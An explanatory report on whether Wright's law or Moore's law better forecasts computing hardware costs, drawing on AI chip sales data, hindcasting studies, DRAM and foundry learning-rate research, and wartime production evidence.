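Demand for AI chips has grown so fast since 2023 that it comes close to an experiment for testing the two models. The research group Epoch AI estimates quarterly spending and performance for 24 of these chips. In constant 2025 dollars, spending rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and the computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold per quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of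 2026.

If cumulative production also grows 2.5-fold a year, Wright's law with the transistor exponent of 0.85 predicts that a dollar will buy about 2.2 times as much computing power each year. With an exponent of 0.32, which corresponds to the 20 percent learning rate, it predicts 1.34 times as much. Epoch AI puts the actual figure for 2023 to 2025 at 1.49, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Matching that figure requires an exponent of about 0.44, or a learning rate of 26 percent. That learning rate is ordinary, but the exponent is only about half the one for transistors, and nobody could have picked it in advance from the transistor data.

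The time trend needs less adjustment. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price-performance of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years before the boom, a gain of 40 percent a year, which is inside the confidence interval for the boom years. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is an average gain of 49 percent a year over nine years, the same as the trend since 2023.

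So hardware progress has not obviously accelerated with the surge in production. This doesn't refute learning by doing, because the test also depends on how fast production was growing before. With an exponent of 0.44, learning would explain both the earlier and later rates of progress if the computing power sold had grown about 2.2-fold a year before 2023. Epoch AI's sales series can't show whether it did, because the series begins in 2023, as earlier coverage is sparse.

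The timing of gains within the boom is harder to explain through learning by doing. Between early 2023 and mid-2024, the computing power sold per quarter rose more than sevenfold, yet performance per dollar improved by only 6 percent a year. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. A smooth time trend doesn't fit this uneven pace either. Learning by doing could still explain it if the benefits of experience reach buyers only when a new design arrives, but the simple version of Wright's law doesn't include such a delay.

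Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 come closer to Wright's case of a single design in continuous production. Epoch AI's figures imply that cumulative sales since the start of 2023 reached about 0.9 million units by the end of that year and 4.3 million by the end of 2025. Over those two years, the inflation-adjusted price fell by 18 percent, or about 8 percent per doubling of cumulative sales, well below Wright's 20 percent. The prices are rough because Epoch AI uses one representative figure for each year, and they are Nvidia's selling prices rather than its production costs.

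It is also unclear which production should count as experience. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, use the same advanced processes for AI chips and other products. Cumulative production has grown very rapidly if AI chips are counted separately. If every transistor ever made counts, the AI boom has changed the growth of the total much less, and Wright's law predicts only a modest acceleration in progress.

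### What chip prices conceal

The margins on AI chips are large enough to hide most of the progress that the models describe. Nvidia's B200 chip module, excluding the server around it, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. That implies a gross margin of about 80 percent, or a price five times the production cost. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85 percent. If Nvidia halved the B200's production cost and kept the price the same, its margin would rise to 90 percent and the price data would show no progress. If competition forced the margin down to 60 percent, the price would halve without any progress in manufacturing.

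Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In Epoch AI's data, Google's v6e TPU delivers about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google designs the TPU for its own use, so its price is close to what Google pays its suppliers, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. When buyers shift from one company's chips to another's, average price-performance can change even if no company's costs have changed.

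Wafer prices have a fairly small effect on the cost of an AI chip. The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, accounts for less than 15 percent of the B200's production cost. The best available index of wafer prices, which Flamm takes from work by David Byrne and colleagues, stops well before the AI boom. Adjusted for quality, foundry prices fell by 16 percent in 2005 and by 8 percent in 2010. Epoch AI reports that advanced wafers have been in tight supply since 2023 and expects the shortage to worsen as the next generation of AI chips moves to a newer process.

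Memory is the largest part of the B200's cost, at $2,900 of $6,400. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on components for the main AI chips rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. Much of this increase came from chips carrying more memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 in an H100. But prices have risen too. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of investment for the 2026 financial year to higher component prices. Meta raised its own investment range by $10 billion and gave the same reason.

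Memory makers were therefore producing more than ever while their prices rose. If price stands in for cost, this contradicts the time trend as much as Wright's law, but it contradicts neither if the makers' costs kept falling and the shortage let them charge more. Price data cannot show whether costs kept falling, partly because the same surge in demand raises both production and margins.

The cost of using AI models is a poor substitute for hardware prices, because better software also lowers it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It then restricted the comparison to open models, to limit the effect of competition, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to more efficient algorithms. Chips that improve by 49 percent a year contribute a factor of only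 about 1.5. Fitting a learning curve to what users pay would therefore attribute to chip production gains that came mostly from software.

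## Which model has forecast better when tested on past data?

Wright's law has forecast slightly better than the generalised Moore's law, but the main tests gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

These tests use hindcasting. The researcher picks a past date, say 1980, fits a model to the data available by then, forecasts the cost in 1981, 1982 and so on, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting date can give hundreds of scored forecasts from one long series.

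Hindcasting is a fairer test of a formula than its fit to past data. Adding an adjustable number to a formula can never worsen its best fit, even if the number only helps it match random bumps that will not recur. A formula that has matched such bumps tends to forecast badly in a hindcast. The test is not completely blind, however, because the people who chose the formula could see the later data, even though those data were not used to fit its numbers. Researchers generalised Moore's law partly because computer hardware had already followed it.

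### Six laws and 62 technologies

In a 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of continuous cost and production data. They describe the study as the first statistically rigorous comparison of the rival laws.

| Law | What the cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | Close to Wright |
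| Moore | Time | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual production (economies of scale) | Worse a short way ahead |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

For each starting date, the researchers fitted every formula to all the earlier data, then used it to forecast every later year in the series. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and predicted cost, so predicting twice the true cost counts as much as predicting half of it. An error of 0.5 on this scale means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about three.

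Simply averaging these errors would be misleading. Forecasts get worse further ahead, and those made in 1980 and 1981 share most of their data, so their errors are not independent. Nagy and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of the errors themselves, which allows for this overlap and for some technologies being harder to forecast than others. Its central equation is

√|error| = a + b × (years ahead)

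where a and b can differ between laws. They dropped Nordhaus's law because of its poor forecasts and fitted the equation to 37,745 errors, or about 7,500 for each remaining law.

For all five laws, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b was between 0.024 and 0.028. With a at 0.175 and b at 0.025, a typical forecast is wrong by about 10 percent after one year, 50 percent after ten, and a factor of almost three after twenty. Even if one law had the lowest values in both ranges and another had the highest, their typical errors after twenty years would be factors of 2.6 and 3.7.

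Wright's lead over Moore was even smaller. Errors grew slightly faster with time under Moore's law, but the difference was only borderline significant at the 5 percent level. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws, so a forecaster could judge the likely error better from knowing the product than from knowing the law. Sahal's equivalence makes the near-tie less surprising, but Erin Baker, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that it was "surprising and useful".

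Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but forecast badly, and DRAM shows how this can happen. Many combinations of learning and time trend match the average rate at which DRAM's cost fell, about 0.45 a year. Cumulative production grew at 0.634 a year, so one such combination is a learning exponent of 2 with a cost that otherwise rises at 0.82 a year (2 × 0.634 − 0.82 ≈ 0.45). If production growth then slowed to 0.5, the formula would predict that cost falls at only 0.18 a year, while Moore's law alone would predict 0.45 and Wright's law alone 0.35. Small changes in production growth can therefore move the combined forecast well outside the range of the two simple ones.

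Nagy and colleagues took Goddard's poorer short-range forecasts as a sign that manufacturers learn from experience, since cumulative production seemed to contain information that annual production lacked. But Moore's law also beat Goddard's at short range, and it uses no production data. Annual production fluctuates more than cumulative production, and time advances steadily, so forecasts based on annual production fluctuate more too. Wright's law may therefore have beaten Goddard's because cumulative production is smoother, rather than because manufacturers learn. Goddard's forecasts were also not much worse, which Nagy and colleagues took as evidence that economies of scale matter.

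The database had too few cases of non-exponential production to distinguish reliably between Moore's law and Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues still suspected that Moore's law would do significantly worse over longer periods, because their 2011 work had found that information technology was improving faster than exponentially. That work had not tested Wright's law.

### How wide is an honest forecast?

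Nagy and colleagues drew a line through all the past data and extended it, even when the latest cost was far from the line. This produces large errors just one year ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year − m + random shock

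Here m is the average rate of decline, as before. The two versions make different predictions after an unexpected price change. Suppose a flood doubles the price of hard drives. The fitted line predicts that the price will return to its old trend the following year, while the random walk predicts a normal decline from the doubled price. The fitted line would do better if the factories reopened quickly, but across many technologies the random walk's forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

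The random walk also gives a formula for the size of the errors. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on n past yearly changes, the expected squared error is approximately

K²·(τ + τ²/n)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second, τ²/n, comes from not knowing the true rate of decline. A small mistake in that rate gets multiplied by the number of years ahead, and more history makes the mistake smaller.

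Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. Using only five yearly changes for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond explained the excess by allowing part of each year's shock to carry over into the next, so that good and bad years tend to cluster. With θ as the size of this carry-over, the expected squared error becomes

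K²·[(1 + 2θ(n−1)/n + θ²)·(τ + τ²/n) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors. To test this match, Farmer and Lafond simulated many datasets in which the model was true and ran the same hindcasts on them. The real errors were within the range of the simulated ones, though close to the edge of that range for forecasts one year ahead. But estimates of θ from the individual series average only about 0.25, so the higher value may also be compensating for other faults in the model.

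The transistor record, for example, covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes, with an m of 0.50 and a K of 0.24. The central forecast for the next ten years is a fall of 10 × 0.50 = 5.0 in log cost, which makes a transistor about 150 times cheaper. The simple formula gives an expected squared error of 0.24² × (10 + 100/37) ≈ 0.73. Allowing for carry-over raises this to 1.32, a standard deviation of 1.15. A 95 percent band extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or a factor of about 9.5 in cost. The band therefore runs from 16 to 1,400 times cheaper, or an annual fall of between 24 and 52 percent.

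DRAM prices are more volatile, with a K of 0.38. The same calculation gives a central forecast that DRAM will be 90 times cheaper in ten years, with a band from 2.5 to about 3,200 times cheaper. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so computing hardware is harder to forecast than slowly improving products such as milk, whose K is 0.02. Farmer and Lafond could not explain the link between fast improvement and large shocks, but suggested that it might reflect a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement might amplify fluctuations.

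Costs can still fall outside bands this wide. According to Intel's figures, its cost per transistor fell by about 17 percent a year between 2002 and 2014. The slowest decline within a twelve-year band calculated from the transistor record is about 25 percent a year. This comparison falls short of a proper hindcast because it sets one company's costs against an industry-wide series that may overlap the same years. Still, it suggests that the formula underestimates the chance of a lasting slowdown, because it assumes that the underlying rate of decline never changes. Farmer and Lafond also found signs that progress was slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years, though they had less data at that range.

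Assuming a constant rate of progress worked fairly well over shorter periods. Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the fitting period from 4 to 16 yearly changes. If rates had been drifting quickly, longer fitting periods might have made the forecasts worse by including outdated data.

### Two models with the same mistakes

Lafond and colleagues applied the same method to Wright's law. In their model, log cost changes each year by −w times the growth in log cumulative production, plus a random shock. If production always grows at the same rate, the expected error is the same as for Moore's law. Otherwise, the part of the error that comes from uncertainty about w depends on how fast production grows after the forecast compared with before. If production's growth rate doubles, that part of the squared error quadruples. The two models' forecasts differ most during a production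 boom, which is also when a Wright forecast is least certain.

Transistor costs are much more volatile than beer costs, so forecast errors for the two cannot simply be averaged. Lafond and colleagues divided each error by the recent volatility of that technology's cost and by the expected growth of errors over time. They scaled both models' errors the same way, which let them pool 51 technologies and compare the models directly.

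The two models nearly always erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law did only slightly better overall, and its advantage was most visible at the longest horizons, where Lafond and colleagues had few forecasts and gave the result little weight.

The two models make similar mistakes on transistors because their forecasts differ by much less than the likely forecast error. Moore's law predicts that log cost will fall by 0.498 a year, and Wright's law predicts 0.494 if cumulative production keeps growing at its average rate. After ten years, the two forecasts differ by about 4 percent, while the 95 percent band around the Moore forecast extends a factor of 9.5 in each direction.

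The hardware series differ in how much of the yearly change in cost each model leaves unexplained. The table gives the standard deviation of this unexplained change. A larger value means a wider forecast band.

| Technology | Moore | Wright |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 0.227 |

Wright's law forecasts about 6 percent better than Moore's law for transistors and almost equally well for DRAM, but 16 percent worse for hard disks and 12 percent worse for laser diodes. Laser diodes should be the most informative of the four because their production growth was by far the most uneven. If experience lowered costs quickly, costs should have fallen most in the years when cumulative production grew most, but a constant annual rate described the changes better. This is only weak evidence against the simple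 form of Wright's law, since the series covers just 12 years and improvements may take more than a year to lower prices.

Alberth (2008), however, found the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend, according to Lafond and colleagues. That result is not directly comparable with the near-ties in other tests, because Alberth used different data and methods and forecast ahead by doublings of cumulative production rather than by calendar years. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that forecasters had yet to agree on a superior method.

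### Which technologies enter the tests

The pooled results are weaker evidence about computing than the number of forecasts suggests, because only four of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Long series also produce many more forecasts than short ones, so American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts up to 20 years ahead, while the four hardware series together account for 16 percent. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively, but most of the 53 are chemicals.

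The data also over-represent successful technologies. Nordhaus objected in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* that "history is written only about the victors", because products that fail in the market never enter the database. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1965 could not have known that the integrated circuit would both survive in the market and show significant improvement. This selection probably makes progress look more predictable than it is, but it gives neither model an obvious advantage.

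In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used more recent costs, for six energy technologies, to test both laws against expert judgement. They compared forecasts made from various past years with actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were better at capturing those costs. However, all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias in long-range forecasts, so a forecaster cannot correct for bias by always adjusting in the same direction.

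### The production figures that Wright's law needs

Lafond and colleagues assumed that production was known and took the figures from the historical record instead of forecasting them. The Wright's law forecasts, which were slightly more accurate, therefore used information that the Moore's law forecasts did not.

A realistic test would include the error in forecasting production. With the transistor exponent of 0.85, an error of 0.10 a year in the log growth rate of cumulative production changes the log cost forecast by 0.85 after ten years, which is a factor of 2.3. This is far larger than Wright's advantage in any of these tests. For forecasting costs at a given date under business as usual, Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate.

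Actual production figures can also contain information about the price. If chips become unexpectedly cheap for reasons unrelated to experience and buyers order more, the hindcast includes the extra production in Wright's law, which then predicts a larger fall in cost, closer to the actual one. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that prices can drive production this way, but set the problem aside to keep the model simple. Part of Wright's narrow lead could therefore come from buyers' response to prices rather than from learning.

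A 2026 test on rockets did not have this advantage. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli fitted Wright's law to launch costs up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years under several assumptions about future payload. The best predictions assumed that payload would keep growing at its 30-year average rate, and they stayed within the model's margin of error until 2023. A purely statistical forecast of payload gave the worst predictions. Terzi and Nicoli concluded that their method probably underestimates future cost reductions under every assumption. Annual payload to orbit grew by an average of 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, but has grown by 31 percent a year since 2020. They did not run the same test for Moore's law, which fitted the whole record slightly less well, explaining 74 percent of the variation in log cost compared with 79 percent for Wright's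 law.

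## Does making more chips cause them to get cheaper?

Making more of a particular chip probably makes it cheaper. There is much less evidence that the experience gained carries over to later generations of chips, which it would have to do for learning by doing to explain Moore's law.

The cost of chips could fall as cumulative production rises for three reasons, which could all operate at once. Manufacturers may learn to make chips more cheaply by making more of them. Buyers may order more chips because they have become cheaper. Or something else may both lower cost and raise production. For instance, a better machine for printing circuits could make chips cheaper to manufacture and also fast enough for phones, which would open a new market.

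Why chips get cheaper matters most to someone who wants to influence their price, because buying extra chips lowers it only if manufacturers learn from making them.

### A learning curve without learning

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, showed how a standard statistical fit can find learning where there is none. The model has two equations. With p for the annual rate at which the price falls, and the other symbols as before, they are

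p = m + wg

g = h + εp

The first adds the effect of learning to a price decline, m, that would happen anyway. The second is buyers' response to price, with h for the growth of demand from other causes. Solving the two together gives

p = (m + wh)/(1 − εw)

g = (h + εm)/(1 − εw)

An analyst who fits Wright's law to this industry, with no allowance for time, will estimate the exponent as p/g:

fitted exponent = (m + wh)/(h + εm)

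This equals the true w only if m is zero. Otherwise the error is

fitted exponent − w = m(1 − εw)/(h + εm)

Steady growth requires εw to be below 1, so the error is positive whenever costs also fall for outside reasons. (The paper's text gives this condition the wrong way round, but its algebra and examples agree with the version here.)

Nordhaus considers a case with no learning. Costs fall by 1 percent a year for reasons unrelated to production, demand grows by 4 percent a year on its own, and the price elasticity of demand is 1. Sales therefore grow by 5 percent a year, and the fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Cumulative production doubles about every 14 years, during which the price falls by 13 percent, so the analyst reports a learning rate of 13 percent. If the true exponent were 0.25 and the other assumptions stayed the same, the fitted exponent would be 0.40, and a learning rate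 of 16 percent would be estimated as 24 percent.

The error can be larger for chips because their costs fall so fast. Suppose m is 0.40, the elasticity is 1.8, h is still 0.04, and again nobody learns anything. The fitted exponent is then 0.40/(0.04 + 0.72) ≈ 0.53, a learning rate of 31 percent.

Adding a time trend to the fit rarely separates the effect of production from that of time when cumulative production and time rise together. Nordhaus tried it on productivity in American business from 1948 to 2007. Fitting cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean that costs fell by 77 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Across 34 industries, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5 without a time trend, and the correlation between the estimates with and without one was 0.009. These tests show that the method is too unreliable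 to confirm or rule out that businesses learn from production.

### When a war set production

Reverse causation disappears if buyers ignore the price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) argues that this was nearly true of American military production in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders changed with events on the battlefield. Price was among the 12 criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 only three remained: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board appointed in 1943 wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In the two equations above, this makes ε roughly zero, so lower weapon prices had almost no effect on orders.

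The war also helped to separate the effects of experience and time, because production rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. Economies of scale cannot easily explain the savings in labour, since monthly output was shrinking. However, cumulative production kept growing as time passed, so data from one vehicle cannot separate their effects.

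Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled many products in three datasets. The table converts their estimated exponents into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
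| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out the time trend exaggerated the effect of learning in all three, as Nordhaus predicted. But some learning effect remained when the trend was included, and Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This is the best evidence that production itself can lower costs.

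The even split is approximate. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch had its own time trend, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. The split also depends on how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. They estimated that the time trend's share could plausibly be as high as about 70 percent. Demand was also not completely independent of cost, since the armed forces could choose the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and a firm that learned quickly could hope for more orders.

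Both parts of the split are also broad. The time trend covers any improvement that didn't depend on a product's own production, while experience covers anything that grew along with that production. New machinery could fall under either. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Liberty ships, a type of wartime cargo ship, which found that most of the apparent learning came from investment in equipment. They had no data on research spending for individual products, so they cannot say how much of the effect of experience was due to research.

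### From munitions to chips

The wartime result applies best to a single chip design in continuous production. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, as in Wright's original case, whereas computing costs have fallen over the long run through many successive designs. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their findings, since many of the experience curves used in policy today also span several designs.

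Wartime manufacturers also had less reason to cut costs than a chip maker does. The government could renegotiate a contract once the costs were known, and usually left the firm a profit of 5 to 13 percent. A chip maker that halves its costs can keep the savings until competitors catch up, so it may learn more from the same amount of production. The effect of experience also varied widely between munitions products, so their average is a poor guide to any one product, especially one outside the sample, such as chips.

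*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American armed forces bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits made in 1965, the year of Moore's first forecast. The forces also paid for research into rival ways of connecting more transistors and required contractors to share technology, so they were raising production while improving the product by other means, the third of the possible causes. Although this looks like another case of demand set from outside, we therefore cannot use falling chip prices in the 1960s to separate the effect of production from the effect of that research.

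### Learning within a generation of memory chips

Chip factories can cut costs by learning to make fewer faulty chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 percent of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that this can fall below 10 percent with experience. If processing costs stay the same, raising the share of working chips from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of each working chip by a factor of nine. The share cannot exceed 100 percent, so any further large savings have to come from something else, such as a new design.

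Irwin and Klenow studied quarterly sales by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no figures for production costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price:

cost = P·(1 − s/ε)

Here s is the firm's share of the market. The formula assumes that firms sell identical chips and compete by choosing how many to make. With an elasticity of 1.8, the first firm to sell a new chip, with the whole market to itself, charges 2.25 times its cost. A firm with 5 percent of the market charges 3 percent more than its cost. The arrival of competitors can therefore cut the price by more than half without any learning, and the formula removes that effect. Firms may also sell early chips below their current cost to gain experience, so the formula subtracts the expected future savings from that cost.

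The learning rate averaged 20 percent. Irwin and Klenow also found that a chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as a chip it made itself. It made no clear difference whether the other firm was in the same country. Suppose a firm has made 10 million of the 100 million chips produced so far. Its experience is equivalent to 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips, of which almost three-quarters comes from its competitors. This gives some support to fitting Wright's law to a whole industry's output.

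The estimates hold up less well against Nordhaus's criticism. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, to 18 percent, but the rates for some chip generations changed a great deal.

| DRAM generation | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K (5-volt version) | 14.0% | 18.5% |
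| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The estimates for the older generations are fairly stable, apart from the first 16K chip. For the 1M chip, the estimated learning almost disappears. The 4M result implies that costs would have risen steeply over time without learning. Irwin and Klenow also cite a 1992 study by the economist Harald Gruber, which found no significant learning in DRAM after allowing for time and current output.

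Data on individual firms are of limited help in separating the effect of experience from that of time. Firms differ in experience at any given date, but their inferred costs all stay close to the market price. At an elasticity of 1.8, the inferred cost is 97 percent of the price for a firm with a 5 percent share and 89 percent for a firm with a 20 percent share. Most of the variation in these costs therefore comes from the fall in the market price, which is common to all the firms and hard to separate from a time trend.

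Another weakness of inferring costs from market shares is that any reason for selling fewer chips shows up as a higher cost. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government encouraged its chip makers to reduce output. Irwin and Klenow calculate that the effect was like a 25 percent rise in Japanese production costs for 64K and 256K chips, though the factories had presumably not become that much less efficient.

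Later work suggests that the 20 percent average may be too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses quarterly firm-level DRAM data, found weaker learning after accounting for firms that make several generations of chips at once. Learning was strongest early in a chip's life, as one would expect if it came mainly from reducing faults. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising the share of working chips, so extra production without that work might reduce costs much less.

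### Does experience survive a new generation?

Irwin and Klenow found that making one generation of DRAM meaningfully lowered the cost of the next in only two of the seven cases they tested, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Consistent with this, seven firms with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market with the 64K chip, while five experienced firms left.

Learning by doing has a serious problem as an explanation of Moore's law, because the cost of a bit could fall a long way even if manufacturers lost all their experience at every change of DRAM generation. Each generation held four times as many bits as the one before. If a mature chip always cost the same to make, the cost of a bit would fall by a factor of four each time, or about 4,000 over the six steps from 4K to 16M. Learning would still affect how quickly each new chip became cheap, but the long-run decline would come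 entirely from fitting more bits on a chip.

Production might still contribute to that decline by teaching engineers how to design the next chip, or equipment makers how to build better machines. Irwin and Klenow's test could easily miss this. They assume that experience from two or more generations back has no effect. They also let each firm start each generation at a different cost, and that starting cost would already reflect any older knowledge the firm brought with it. So their result is good evidence against a direct carry-over on the factory floor, but weaker evidence against slower and less direct kinds of learning.

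The DRAM result also conflicts with research on another type of memory. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning between generations was "pervasive" for EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off. EPROM makers learned mainly from their own production, but also from their competitors. The results on learning between generations may differ because of the chips or the research methods, but either way the DRAM result cannot be generalized to the whole industry.

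### Newer evidence from foundries

The most recent estimates, which Goldberg and colleagues revised in February 2026, cover logic and other non-memory chips. They use 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which companies without factories reported what they paid foundries for wafers. The learning rate depends heavily on what counts as experience.

| What counts as experience | Learning rate |
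|---|---|
| A supplier's own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% |

In the broadest version of the model, a wafer made with a different technology adds 0.18 times as much experience as one made with the same technology, and a wafer made abroad adds 0.14 times as much as one made in the same country. Experience therefore carries over between technologies to some extent, contrary to most of the DRAM results. The survey records only each foundry's country, so the model treats each country as a single supplier. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where one company dominates, but a rougher approximation elsewhere.

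The highest estimate depends on how Goldberg and colleagues interpret the prices of latecomers. When Chinese foundries began offering 90-nanometre chips, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had at first, and their prices then fell slowly. If each country learned only from its own production, this slow decline would suggest very little learning. If Chinese foundries had already benefited from production in Taiwan and Japan, their low starting price also counts as learning, and the estimated rate rises.

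But latecomers would also start at a lower price if the equipment for making 90-nanometre chips had simply improved in the meantime. The model allows for wages, lasting cost differences between countries, and quarterly changes that affect every technology equally, but not for progress over time that is specific to one technology. Goldberg and colleagues count better equipment as part of learning across borders, which they acknowledge may reflect learning in general rather than learning by doing. Almost half of the 22 percent is therefore based on evidence that cannot separate the effect of production from other sources of progress.

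All three rates also describe the price of a wafer made with a given technology, so they leave out the gain from moving to a newer one. For decades, each such move roughly halved the area of a transistor. Even if a foundry's costs followed a 22 percent learning curve for every technology it offered, the long-run fall in the cost of a transistor would depend largely on how often a new technology arrived.

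## Could research, investment or planning explain the trend better than either model?

Research probably explains more of the long-run trend than elapsed time or production experience does. But research spending grew along with everything else in the chip industry, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Investment in new equipment helps explain how research reached the factories, and planning helps explain why new generations of chips arrived so regularly.

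### What it cost to keep the pace

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured the research effort behind Moore's law. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from 1971 to 2014, then divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. Less talented researchers count for less in this measure because they earn less.

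Research effort rose 18-fold, or by about 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which they call density, and assumed that this number doubled every two years throughout. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Because they assumed constant growth, productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

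The size of the fall depends on whose research counts.

| Research included | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Each firm's spending weighted by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and makers of memory and other specialised chips given half weight | 11-fold |
| All spending by chip firms, with conglomerates and makers of specialised chips given less weight | 26-fold |
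| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold |

The Intel figure is misleading because it mostly reflects the company's own growth. Intel was very young in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. The most cautious estimate is still a large, 8-fold fall. Missing data from the early years could exaggerate all of these figures. Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild to limit the problem, but company accounts may still leave out military-funded research.

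These findings fit poorly with a pure time trend, which leaves out research effort. Taken literally, it implies that companies could have kept research at its 1971 level and made the same progress. If effort did matter, the time trend could hold only if improvement happened to get harder at almost exactly the rate at which companies hired more people.

A simple research model removes the coincidence. Let N be the number of transistors on a chip and R the research effort, and suppose that

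growth rate of N = c·R·N^(−β)

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Between 1971 and 2014, N rose by a factor of about three million and R by a factor of 18, so a constant growth rate requires β to be ln 18/ln 3,000,000 ≈ 0.19. To keep the doubling time constant, each doubling of the transistor count then requires about 14 percent more researchers than the last.

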